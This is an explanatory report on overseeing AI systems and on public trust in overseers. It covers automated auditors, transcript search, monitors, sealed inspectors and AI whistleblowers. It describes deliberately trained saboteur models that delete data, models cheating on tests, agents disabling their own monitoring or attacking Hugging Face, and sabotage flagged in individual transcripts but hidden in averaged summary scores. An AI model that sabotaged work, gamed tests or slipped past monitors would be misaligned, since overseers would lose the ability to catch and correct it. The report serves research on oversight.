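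Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues ran a test closer to real practice in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026). They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An AI auditor tested all five with the settings Anthropic uses before a release. A human researcher then had two hours to study the results and identify the saboteurs.

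| Test | AI auditor's basic result | Result with help |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-goal game, July 2025 (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*) | Solved 13% of the time | 42%, with many agents working in parallel and pooling their findings |
| 56 models with planted habits (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Right habit in 35.5% of runs, by chat alone | 58.0%, with the best extra tool |
| Three saboteurs and two harmless models (Treutlein and colleagues) | One saboteur found | All three found and neither harmless model flagged, with a human reading transcripts |

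The success rates in AuditBench are generous because the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. An overseer who published all ten would make at least nine false or irrelevant accusations. Every model in the set also had a planted habit, so the test couldn't measure how often an agent accuses a model without one. Treutlein and colleagues did include two models without planted habits, but that is far too few to estimate the false alarm rate. On the other hand, Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, which would probably find more.

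Some tools produced good evidence when researchers tried them separately but didn't always help the agent, which underused them, couldn't pick out the useful parts of their output, or failed to draw the right conclusion. Tools for examining a model's internals did worse overall than tools that only query it in varied ways. This slightly weakens the case for white-box access, at least until agents get better at using it.

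In the sabotage test, the AI auditor's notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but for two of the three saboteurs its summary left this out and its average scores looked normal. A few high scores barely change an average. For example, if 20 of 2,000 transcripts score 9 out of 10 for sabotage and the rest score 1, the average is only 1.08. The human researcher found these two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

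These saboteurs had no training in hiding their sabotage, so we can infer little from the result about models that conceal their aims. The harmless models also behaved worse than commercial Claude models, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out by their scores. Treutlein and colleagues think the AI auditor would have succeeded alone if it had compared the saboteurs with an ordinary commercial model.

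AI auditors can also make a model look safer than it is by failing to test it properly. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that existing auditors often refuse to play a malicious user, or play one too feebly to get a harmful response, and proposes auditors built for that role. Another problem is that auditors' test conversations often look artificial. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an auditor instructions, tools and code from actual products. Its test conversations then passed for real ones 32.8% of the time by their measure, up from 4.6%. Even with automated tests, an outside evaluator would still need the company to hand over those materials.

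### Searching transcripts

Other tools analyse records of what agents have already done. Transluce, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, makes one called Docent. Transluce's *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI* lists more than 25 organisations that have used it, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR, Apollo and government evaluators.

Someone using Docent first describes the behaviour they are looking for. This can be hard because people disagree about, for example, what counts as flattery. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* explains that Docent turns a loose description into a detailed written rubric, which gives people specific criteria to debate.

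Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) demonstrates the next steps by looking for cheating on a programming test:

1. The user asks an AI coding agent to find runs in which a model may have cheated.
2. The agent writes a plan. An ordinary database query will pick out 200 successful runs, and a language model will read each one and judge it against the rubric.
3. Docent displays the plan, including the exact question for the language model, and waits for the user to approve it.
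4. The language model reads the runs and cites the passages behind each judgment.
5. The user checks those passages.

Transluce used this method to find instances of cheating in about 15 minutes. It introduced the approval step because AI analysts can misread data, make unjustified assumptions or pick examples that suit a neat story, and none of this is visible in the finished report. Nobody read all 200 runs by hand, so the number of cheats the tool missed is unknown.

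Reading transcripts can also show that a score is misleading. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page, describes how Transluce investigated why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor on a test of computer tasks. The drop occurred because the newer model ran out of time in 49% of its attempts, compared with 29% for the older one. An overseer who saw only the scores might have concluded that the newer model was less capable.

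The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has built similar tools to catch models cheating on its tests, as it describes in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. The center's parent agency, NIST (2025), expects these tools to become more valuable but thinks evaluators still need to work on making them reliable.

Companies also use AI to monitor their own agents. In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor that had covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months. It sent about 1,000 moderately serious alerts to human reviewers, many of them triggered by OpenAI's own tests. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately, as well as some they had not reported. That is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, so nobody knows how many cases both they and the monitor missed. A monitor is also useful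 only where a company installs it, and OpenAI was still slow to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face that summer.

### Finding leads for journalists

Investigative journalists were using computers to sort large document sets long before chatbots existed. CNTI, a research centre on news and technology, reviewed 44 studies of how investigative journalists use AI. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, for instance, used software that learns from examples to search more than 100,000 regulatory documents about American doctors. The software picked out about 6,000 likely cases of sexual misconduct, few enough for reporters to investigate.

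The reporters could check the 6,000, but the software may also have missed cases among the other 94,000. To estimate how many, they could read a random sample. If 300 discarded documents contain no cases, the true share is probably below 1% (a rule of thumb is 3 divided by the sample size), which could still mean up to 940 missed cases. To be fairly confident that the software had missed fewer than 100, the reporters would have to read about 2,800 discarded documents and find none. An overseer who uses AI to sort a company's transcripts could run the same check.

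AI can also gather evidence. Researchers working with the Dutch magazine De Groene Amsterdammer set up fake TikTok accounts and had an AI model watch videos as a user would. TikTok detected each account's interests within seconds and began pushing videos about eating disorders within minutes. People could have run this experiment by hand, but only on a much smaller scale.

These tools are least useful for learning things that nobody has put into a database, which is what most distinguishes investigative reporting. A program can't persuade a frightened engineer to talk, for example. CNTI also warns that newsrooms come to depend on the companies that supply their technology. During the war with Iran, the satellite company Planet Labs restricted its images at the US government's request, and reporters lost a way to check where strikes had landed.

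This problem is more awkward for a reporter investigating an AI company, because uploading a leaked document to that company's chatbot could expose the source. Even Hugging Face, itself an AI company, had to stop using commercial AI services to read the logs of its own breach, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Newsrooms can avoid some of this risk by running an openly available model on their own computers, though it may be less capable.

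### An inspector that can keep a secret

Anthropic refused to show METR's full report to a British parliamentary committee because the redacted material could help competitors. An AI inspector might be able to answer a question about such material without anyone outside the company seeing it. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, outline how this could work, using a regulator who wants to know whether a business stores its customers' passwords safely:

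1. The regulator and the business agree on a model, the exact question and the permitted answers, here YES and NO.
2. The business supplies its code and database access to the model inside a sealed computing environment.
3. The model examines them and chooses an answer.
4. Only that answer leaves, and the environment erases everything else.

A regulator could ask an AI company whether any agent had switched off its own monitoring in the past month. Both sides would have to verify three things.

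| What both sides must verify | How they can do it | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Which model ran, with which question | The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software | The chip's maker, and the model's judgment |
| What data it read | They compare a fingerprint of the data with one made when the company created the records | That the company recorded everything in the first place |
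| That nothing else left | The software has no network connection and can release only agreed answers | That nobody can infer secrets from, say, the chip's timing or power use |

The chip's signature is called an attestation. It has roughly this form:

attestation = Sign(fingerprint of the software, fresh random number)

The chip signs with a secret key that its maker built in. If anyone changes the software, its fingerprint changes. The person checking chooses the random number, which stops the company from reusing an old attestation.

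The requirement in the second row of the table is the hardest to meet. An attestation can prove that a model read a particular set of logs, but not that the set was complete. METR had the same problem at OpenAI, which first gave it only 285 selected transcripts. If a company had to deposit fingerprints of its logs with an outsider every day, it couldn't later remove an embarrassing log unnoticed, though it could still fail to log something in the first place.

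Limiting the inspector to YES or NO protects secrets much better than letting it write freely. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a prototype that answers questions about confidential documents in ordinary prose. Without safeguards, small open models revealed secrets in up to 100% of hostile tests. Retraining the models and adding a second one to check and rewrite their answers cut the rate to about 5% or less. That would still be too high for a company's most valuable secrets, because at 5% per attempt, someone who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 64% chance of learning something.

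Even a YES or NO answer reveals a little information. Twenty such answers can distinguish among 2^20 possibilities, or about a million, so a regulator who could ask unlimited questions could gradually extract a secret. The two sides therefore need to agree on which questions the regulator may ask and how many.

In an August 2026 trial of part of this system, Google let AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute test a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in a sealed environment. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see their test questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Hiding the questions addresses Bucknall and colleagues' worry that companies could train on them. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the British institute had used only public material, so neither side risked revealing anything confidential.

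MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the trial's weaknesses. AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code. The environment ran on Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and checked the attestation, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. AVERI gave its results only to Google, so the public learned that the method worked but not how safe Gemini was. The trial needed little extra computing, with encryption adding an estimated 5% or less. Most of the effort went into legal work and code review.

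AVERI graded the answers itself, so the trial tested the sealed environment and not an AI inspector's judgment, which is the weaker part of the proposal. When Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check solutions to a simple colouring puzzle, it was right only 35% of the time. It did better at writing a program to check them. Current models are far more capable, but the inspector should probably still use ordinary code for questions with exact answers, such as whether a file exists, and save the model's judgment for questions that need it.

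Cryptographers would prefer a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a claim is true while revealing nothing else. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) studies how far this could work for AI. Such proofs would remove the need to trust a chipmaker, but *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) argues that they require too much computation for routine use with large language models.

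An AI inspector could matter most in checks between governments. An article in Lawfare argues that the United States and China could use private computation to check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that AI systems able to do much of this confidential work were one to four years away. It also warned that a model capable of the work might not be trustworthy enough to do it.

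### AI systems as whistleblowers

An AI inspector answers questions that people have agreed on, but an AI system doing ordinary work inside a company might come across wrongdoing that nobody had thought to ask about. The blog post *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes that AI companies train such systems to report it. In its main example, an agent working on training software discovers that an outside account can reach unreleased models. The agent traces this access to a change made by its own user, who has also disabled the security alerts, and reports this without telling the user.

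The strongest argument for using AI systems as overseers is that AI is taking over the work through which employees would notice misconduct. If agents write the code and run the experiments, there may be no engineer who knows enough to blow the whistle. In 2021, Brand's *Corporate Whistleblowing and Regtech* considered "whistlebots" and pointed out that software can't lose its job or its friends. This is a real advantage, since most of the 30 human whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study suffered retaliation.

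AI systems also often lack context. The post describes a hypothetical agent that notices someone has removed three safety tests. The agent doesn't know that two senior engineers approved the change and that better tests replaced the old ones. If it reported sabotage at once, it would accuse innocent people.

False accusations could easily outnumber true ones, even if the agents were very accurate. Suppose a company's agents carry out 10 million tasks a year, and 100 of them contain evidence of serious misconduct. If the agents report 90% of the real cases and wrongly report only 0.1% of the other tasks, they will file 90 true reports and about 10,000 false ones. For half the reports to be true, the share of other tasks wrongly reported would have to fall to about 0.001%.

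People could also abuse the system. An employee might plant evidence against a rival, or a company might quietly block reports about its executives. An agent may need to record its suspicions where its user can't read them, so that a suspect doesn't find out, but a misaligned model could hide things in the same place. The post suggests letting the company's monitors read these notes, which helps unless the monitoring team is involved.

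Anthropic doesn't want its models to blow the whistle yet. The post quotes its report on Claude Opus 4.7, which found that the model sometimes did so in tests where an organisation was deliberately hiding serious harm. Anthropic called this unintended and advised customers not to combine powerful tools with information that could look like evidence of major wrongdoing. Its caution is reasonable while nobody knows how often a model's claims of wrongdoing would be right.

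An AI system that had good evidence would have nowhere suitable to send it. The reporting channels that California's SB 53 requires are for employees, and no government seems to have set up a body to receive reports from AI systems. Existing offices would struggle with the number of reports, since critics say the Securities and Exchange Commission already has too few people to sort the tips it gets from humans.

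A company could start with an internal channel that sends reports to its board's safety committee as well as its managers. It should treat each report as a lead, and have a person confirm the evidence before anyone is named or punished. It could also plant fake misconduct, and innocent behavior that resembles misconduct, to measure how often its agents are right. Companies have little reason to do this voluntarily because the reports could embarrass them, so the post suggests that regulation may be necessary.

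### How AI overseers could fail

**The company builds its own overseer.** In the sabotage test, Anthropic supplied the models being audited, the AI auditor and the human researcher. A company could tune such an auditor to be lenient, or the auditor might favor a closely related model without anyone intending it. Outside evaluators can reduce this risk by using a rival company's model. In its Docent demonstration, Transluce used Anthropic's Claude to plan the search and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to do the reading.

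Trestman's *Open Watchbot Transparency* proposes a more ambitious remedy, in which companies would open their systems to constant inspection by "watchbots", AI auditors that the public could examine and help design. Open designs would let critics find biases but also let companies rehearse for the inspection. Because the scheme is voluntary, the companies with the most to hide would probably stay out.

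There is still little evidence that these remedies work. AuditBench is public, so outsiders can at least measure how well an AI auditor performs. But its Claude agent investigated altered versions of Meta's and Alibaba's models, so the results can't show whether Claude would be lenient towards another Claude.

**The overseer has the same blind spots as its subject.** Route Fifty warns that two models trained on similar data may share biases. A related problem arose in one of the Claude incidents, where a monitor would have accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Using varied methods should help, and AuditBench offers some evidence. Petri, an automated testing tool, lowered the agent's overall success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%. But in 41 of 64 runs with Petri, the agent identified models that defer too much to users, compared with 17 using chat alone. Chat was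 much better at finding a hidden concern for animal welfare. An overseer that used both would have missed less than one that used only the tool with the higher average.

**AI reviewers may favour AI-written work.** Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reported that models preferred their own output to better human work. An AI reviewer might therefore favour a company's polished, AI-written safety report over a human critic's clumsy but correct objection. Removing the authors' names may not help if the model recognises the style. A better safeguard is for people to grade a random sample without seeing the AI's verdicts, then look for a pattern in the disagreements. Epoch graded the models' work by hand, so it could compare their preferences with an independent standard.

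**People approve the results without reading them.** Reviewers who see hundreds of correct AI reports will be tempted to skim the next one. In the sabotage test, a reviewer who trusted the summaries would have cleared two of the three saboteurs. Rare faults are hard to spot even when people are trying. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did.

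Airports deal with this by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that baggage screeners check. This keeps screeners alert and shows their managers who misses them. An oversight body could do the same by occasionally giving its reviewers an AI report with a known error, such as a citation that doesn't support the claim. It could then publish how many errors they caught.

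## What makes people trust an oversight body, and when should they?

Most of the public has to judge an oversight body by who runs it, who pays for it and what other people think of it. The body could plant errors to test its reviewers and publish how many they caught, but few people would read the figures, and fewer could tell whether the errors were hard to catch.

### Whom the public trusts

Americans tend to trust independent experts with AI more than they trust the government, and they trust AI companies least. Four surveys show that the figures depend heavily on the question. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 Gallup survey. Anthropic (2026) published a survey it had hired the polling company YouGov to run. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) used a panel run by the research organisation RAND.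 Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a survey from the weeks in June when the US government was keeping Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market.

| Survey | People asked | Question (shortened) | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | US adults, 2025 | Who should test the safety of AI systems before release? (several answers allowed) | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
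| Anthropic | 51,993 Americans aged 16 or over, November–December 2025 | Whom do you trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used? | Independent experts 43%, federal government 20%, international bodies 20%, AI companies 15% |
| Sargent and colleagues | 2,000 US adults, March–April 2025 | Whom would you trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems? | "None of the above" came first; most of the others chose a multinational or public-private partnership |
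| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, June 2026 | Whom do you trust more to judge whether an AI model is safe? | The government 30%, Anthropic 14% |

The phrase "independent experts" is appealing and lets people imagine who the experts are and who pays them. A real, named evaluator with donors and former OpenAI staff might score lower. The RAND question is also about operating AI rather than inspecting it.

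People seem more certain that they want oversight than about who should provide it. In the RAND survey, 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable systems at 6 or more out of 10, but "None of the above" was more popular than any institution. In Verasight's survey, 89% wanted independent reviewers to examine the most powerful models, including 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans. But when Anthropic asked people to pick the three best ways to make AI serve humanity, more chose making companies legally liable for harm (47%) than "independent watchdogs with real power" (29%).

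Some traditional watchdogs have little public trust. In a June 2026 poll, 9% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in Congress and 17% in newspapers, compared with 20% in large technology companies (Gallup, 2026). The question wasn't about AI, but the answers suggest that a committee or newspaper that exposes an AI company can't count on the public to take its side.

Trust in government also depends on who is governing. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares answers from 2024, under President Biden, with those of 5,119 adults in February 2026, under President Trump. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Because these shifts partly offset each other, the national figure rose only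 from 62% to 67%.

Opinion varies even more between countries. In a 2025 survey of 25 countries, 89% of Indians but 22% of Greeks trusted their own country to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*. The median share who trusted the European Union to regulate AI was 53%, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China, according to Pew's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*.

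### Do certificates change people's minds?

A certificate could help people who don't know whom to trust, but experiments suggest that much depends on who issues it. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that "trust seals" generally did not change how much participants trusted an AI system, but did raise trust among those who trusted the institution behind the seal. A seal from a new AI auditor that hardly anyone has heard of would therefore do little to raise trust. Participants wanted verification most, but they understood seals based on it the least.

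In an online experiment, 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, those who were told it was certified trusted it modestly more, rating their trust at 3.53 on average compared with 3.19 for the others, and were about 5% less vigilant. After people had used the system, its reliability mattered most, and they felt more let down when a certified system performed badly. These figures come from OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, an AI vendor's summary, which is weaker evidence than the study itself. If they are right, a certificate makes people less careful before they have any experience with the system, so a bad certificate could do harm.

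Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with traffic-light labels. They trusted the products with better labels more and would pay more for them. But they rated products without a label about the same as those with a middling one, so a company that expects a poor label would do better to avoid the test.

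Those labels graded the product, but an AI Assurance Level grades the auditor's confidence. Pfeuffer's result therefore doesn't show that people can tell a thin audit from a thorough one. Someone who sees "AAL-3" next to a company's name may well mistake it for a high safety score. Auditors could reduce this confusion by always printing the finding and the confidence together, for example "Safeguards: poor. Confidence: high."

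### Trust in those who deserve it

In the 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC and in later work, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people should aim to trust the trustworthy and distrust the untrustworthy. On this view, a rise in public trust is not progress in itself. People have to judge whether someone is honest, competent and reliable at a particular task. For example, it could be reasonable to trust METR to look for sabotage by a model but not to judge how a chatbot affects children.

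Suppose 40% of the public trusts a careful evaluator and 30% trusts a careless one. A publicity campaign for AI audits then raises both figures by 20 points. People trust both evaluators more, but they are no better at telling them apart, and half the public now trusts the careless one. If trust in the careful evaluator had instead risen to 60% while trust in the careless one fell to 10%, average trust would have stayed at 35%, but people's trust would be much better placed.

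O'Neill thinks that people need evidence they can understand and check, and that publishing more information often doesn't provide it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) sets a similar standard for AI systems, which should demonstrate their quality "with evidence the public can inspect". Neither redacted evidence nor a 200-page technical report that few people can follow meets this standard.

Still, a layperson can judge some things about an evaluator without understanding machine learning, such as whether it has ever published a finding its host disliked, or corrected a mistake before someone forced it to. O'Neill also suggests people show trustworthiness by making themselves vulnerable, as a shop does when it promises refunds. An evaluator could similarly offer a reward to anyone who finds a serious error in its reports, and publish the error.

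### Building distrust into an institution

Johann Laux, a researcher at Oxford, wants to design oversight so that people need less faith in the overseers. The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who observed that democracies earn trust by institutionalising distrust. Elections, independent courts and the separation of powers are all designed on the assumption that officials may be incompetent or corrupt, which makes it safer to rely on those officials.

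Laux derives six principles for people who oversee AI systems, mainly in public institutions. METR is a private body that works at companies' invitation, so it is a demanding case for them:

1. Justification: overseers should provide evidence that they can do the job. METR explains its reasoning at length, but readers can't tell from this how often its reviewers miss something. Trials with planted faults would give them a better idea.
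2. Periodical mandates: overseers should rotate, so that they don't grow too close to the people they oversee. METR has been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised evaluators "ongoing" access. Rotation would cost METR some of its knowledge of the company, a trade-off that Laux acknowledges.
3. Collective decisions: several people should decide together, in case one of them is biased or corrupt. Laux adds that two are usually too few to gain much from pooling their judgments, and that groups do better when their members think differently. METR has six people inside Anthropic, but if they share the same assumptions, their errors won't cancel out.
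4. Limited competence, meaning limited powers: no institution should hold too much power, and others with similar expertise should be able to check it. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so there is little danger of it abusing its powers. Anthropic's other evaluators could check METR's work, but only if they examined some of the same questions.
5. Justiciability and accountability: people should be able to appeal against bad oversight or take it to court. METR does worst here. An outsider who thinks it has missed a danger can publish a criticism, but METR has no duty to answer.
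6. Transparency: the public should know how overseers work, how well they perform and whether they use AI, in terms that laypeople can follow. METR does best here, having disclosed its security lapses and the ways its need for access affected its judgment. Much of this is in long documents written for specialists.

METR couldn't fix its weaknesses on rotation and appeals by itself, because rotation requires other evaluators who can take over, and an appeal requires someone outside METR to hear it.

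Rules built on distrust take time away from the work they regulate. O'Neill complained that Britain's growing demands for accountability made teachers and doctors spend their time on targets and records, sometimes to the detriment of the people they served. AI evaluators could also spend so much time documenting their independence that they have less time to investigate.

### Audits as ritual

The accounting scholar Michael Power made a related criticism of auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can't check everything a large organisation does, so they examine its systems of control instead, and the organisation learns to produce the records they look for. The result reassures people, although nobody may have checked whether the organisation's work is any good. When something goes wrong, people tend to demand more audits and seldom ask whether auditing works.

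The French company PIP shows how badly trust in a certifier can be misplaced. PIP sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone to clinics around the world until regulators stopped it in 2010. The German firm TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system, but it announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it too. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that the law didn't generally require a certifier to make surprise visits or test the implants, although patients had good reason to assume that somebody had done so.

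The White House accord could produce similar rituals, because it calls for outside auditors to assess a company's internal controls. An auditor might confirm that a company has a monitoring team, a written procedure and a file of weekly reports, without learning whether the monitors would catch a misbehaving agent. METR's exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI avoided this problem by having outsiders attack the monitoring systems.

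*Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) warns that even technical verification can create misplaced trust, because dishonest developers can exploit loopholes in it. The Gujarat experiment, in which better-designed audits led factories to pollute less, is good evidence against giving up on auditing, a conclusion sometimes drawn from Power's argument. Auditors need to test some of the work directly and without warning, as well as check the paperwork about it.

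### The expectations gap

Auditors can mislead the public even when they do their job properly. In 1896 an English judge said that an auditor was a watchdog but not a bloodhound, and auditors and the public have disagreed about what the job involves ever since. Financial auditors promise "reasonable assurance" that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. They test samples, so a competent auditor can miss a clever fraud. They don't guarantee that there is no fraud, or that the company is well run or a good investment. Many people think they do, and feel cheated when a company with clean accounts collapses.

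In 1993 the accounting researcher Brenda Porter divided this expectations gap into three parts, which apply just as well to AI:

| Part of the gap | Example in AI | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The public expects something no auditor could deliver | A reader thinks a favourable audit guarantees that no future model will cause a disaster | Plainer reports |
| The public expects something reasonable that the standards don't require | A reader assumes that an audit of "safety" covers the theft of model weights, but the auditor only had to test behaviour | Broader standards |
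| The auditor falls short of the standards | The auditor was supposed to interview staff and didn't | Inspection and penalties |

Auditors have an incentive to blame the public for the whole gap between what it expects from an audit and what it gets. But it is reasonable to expect a safety audit to cover the theft of model weights, and if the audit doesn't, better explanations won't solve that problem. In the meantime, it would help to list briefly on the report's first page what the auditor didn't examine.

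### Whose trust counts?

Experts can find mistakes that others would miss, so laypeople reasonably take cues from them. But AI safety researchers form a small community with many shared assumptions. There would be more reason to trust an evaluator's work if statisticians, security engineers and accident investigators from outside the field also found it convincing.

Affected communities may notice harms that the experts overlook. HIIG gives the example of SyRI, a system the Dutch government used to detect welfare fraud. It disproportionately targeted poor neighbourhoods and migrant communities, whose residents had a much stronger reason to look for faults than the officials who used the system. A court ruled that SyRI violated human rights.

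An overseer is more likely to last if the governing party's opponents trust it, because an election can destroy its authority if only that party's supporters believe its findings. Judging by Pew's figures, an American federal agency would struggle to win that trust. An independent reviewer may have a better chance, since the two parties agreed closely in Verasight's survey. That agreement could fade, though, once a real reviewer criticises a company that one party likes.

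Oversight bodies also need the trust of other countries, because AI systems cross borders and any treaty on AI would need inspectors whom rivals accept. Only 13% of Americans trust China to regulate AI effectively, and Chinese officials would have little reason to accept the word of an American auditor. An AAL-4 audit would help because each side could choose its own team. Voters may still resist. Sargent and colleagues found that Americans liked multinational partnerships, but *AI Governance*, a survey by the advocacy group Fathom, reports that support for international coordination on advanced AI dropped sharply once the question made clear that the United States would give up some control.

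No overseer can satisfy all of these groups. A company's admirers are the least useful guide because they would accept almost any favourable report, while a sceptic needs strong evidence to believe that such a report is more likely right than wrong. An overseer that wants to know whether its work is convincing should therefore ask its critics what would change their minds.

### Who sits on the body, and who can complain?

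The public seems to want both scientists and public authorities involved in decisions about advanced AI. In a US survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter controls on AI, people ranked international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations above AI companies when asked who should decide how advanced AI develops.

An overseer has to answer questions of fact and questions of value, and these require different people. Specialists can better estimate how likely a model is to help someone make a weapon. They have no special authority to decide how much of that risk society should accept, or whether to spend the year's oversight budget on weapons risks or on chatbots that harm teenagers. Teachers, patients, workers and people chosen by lot could reasonably share those decisions.

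HIIG warns that including such people can become tokenism if they have no real power. An oversight body could avoid this by letting its lay members choose some of its investigations and publish dissents. Some evidence suggests that public participation builds trust. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* cites Taiwan, where former digital minister Audrey Tang credits reforms, including new digital tools, with raising citizens' trust from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. Taiwan also changed governments and handled the start of the pandemic well in those years, so the reforms probably explain only part of the rise.

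Companies have much more opportunity than anyone else to object to an evaluation. They can dispute the evaluator's draft, while a user who thinks the evaluator ignored a serious harm sees only the finished report. The EU's AI Act offers a partial model. It lets people complain to a national authority about breaches of the act, and it requires an appeal procedure against decisions by "notified bodies", the organisations that certify some high-risk AI systems. Neither route covers voluntary evaluations like METR's.

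An AI oversight body could accept complaints about its reports from companies, users and its own sources, and have someone who didn't work on the report decide each one by a fixed date. It should publish the outcome, including any correction. An appeal shouldn't delay an urgent warning, because if it did, companies would appeal against every warning. The body would also need to sort complaints efficiently, or most people who complained would never get a ruling, as happens at Meta's Oversight Board.

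### When trust and trustworthiness come apart

TÜV Rheinland's certificate gave patients confidence in implants that nobody had properly checked. An AI auditor with a famous name could give people the same confidence in a dangerous model. Trusting a bad overseer is probably worse than distrusting a good one, because people who trust a bad overseer stop looking for problems themselves. The failure may stay hidden until it causes a disaster, after which people may stop trusting careful auditors as well.

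A sound overseer that nobody believes is also a serious problem. In November 2020, Georgia officials recounted about five million presidential ballots by hand, with observers from both parties, and confirmed that Joe Biden had won the state. For years afterward, polls found that most Republicans doubted Biden's national victory was legitimate. The recount still mattered because courts and officials could rely on it. But Sargent and colleagues warn that even technically sound AI oversight may meet resistance if the public distrusts the institution in charge. A company could exploit that distrust by dismissing a correct warning as the work of partisans or doomsayers.

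An unpopular overseer would do better to let its critics nominate a qualified reviewer, give that reviewer the same access and duties of confidentiality as its own staff, and publish the reviewer's conclusions unedited. Some critics would still refuse to believe the result, but the overseer would learn something if any of them had a sound objection. It will be tempted instead to hire a publicist or tone down the findings that annoy people most. Either might raise its ratings without giving anyone a better reason to believe it, and toning down findings would make it less trustworthy.

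When an overseer is popular but careless, somebody has to damage its reputation by repeating its tests and publishing what it missed. Companies that hold its certificates have no reason to do this, and readers satisfied with its reports don't know that they should. A rival evaluator, a journalist or an inspector with the power to open its files will usually have to do it. Public trust in auditors may fall as a result, and it should if the auditors were careless.
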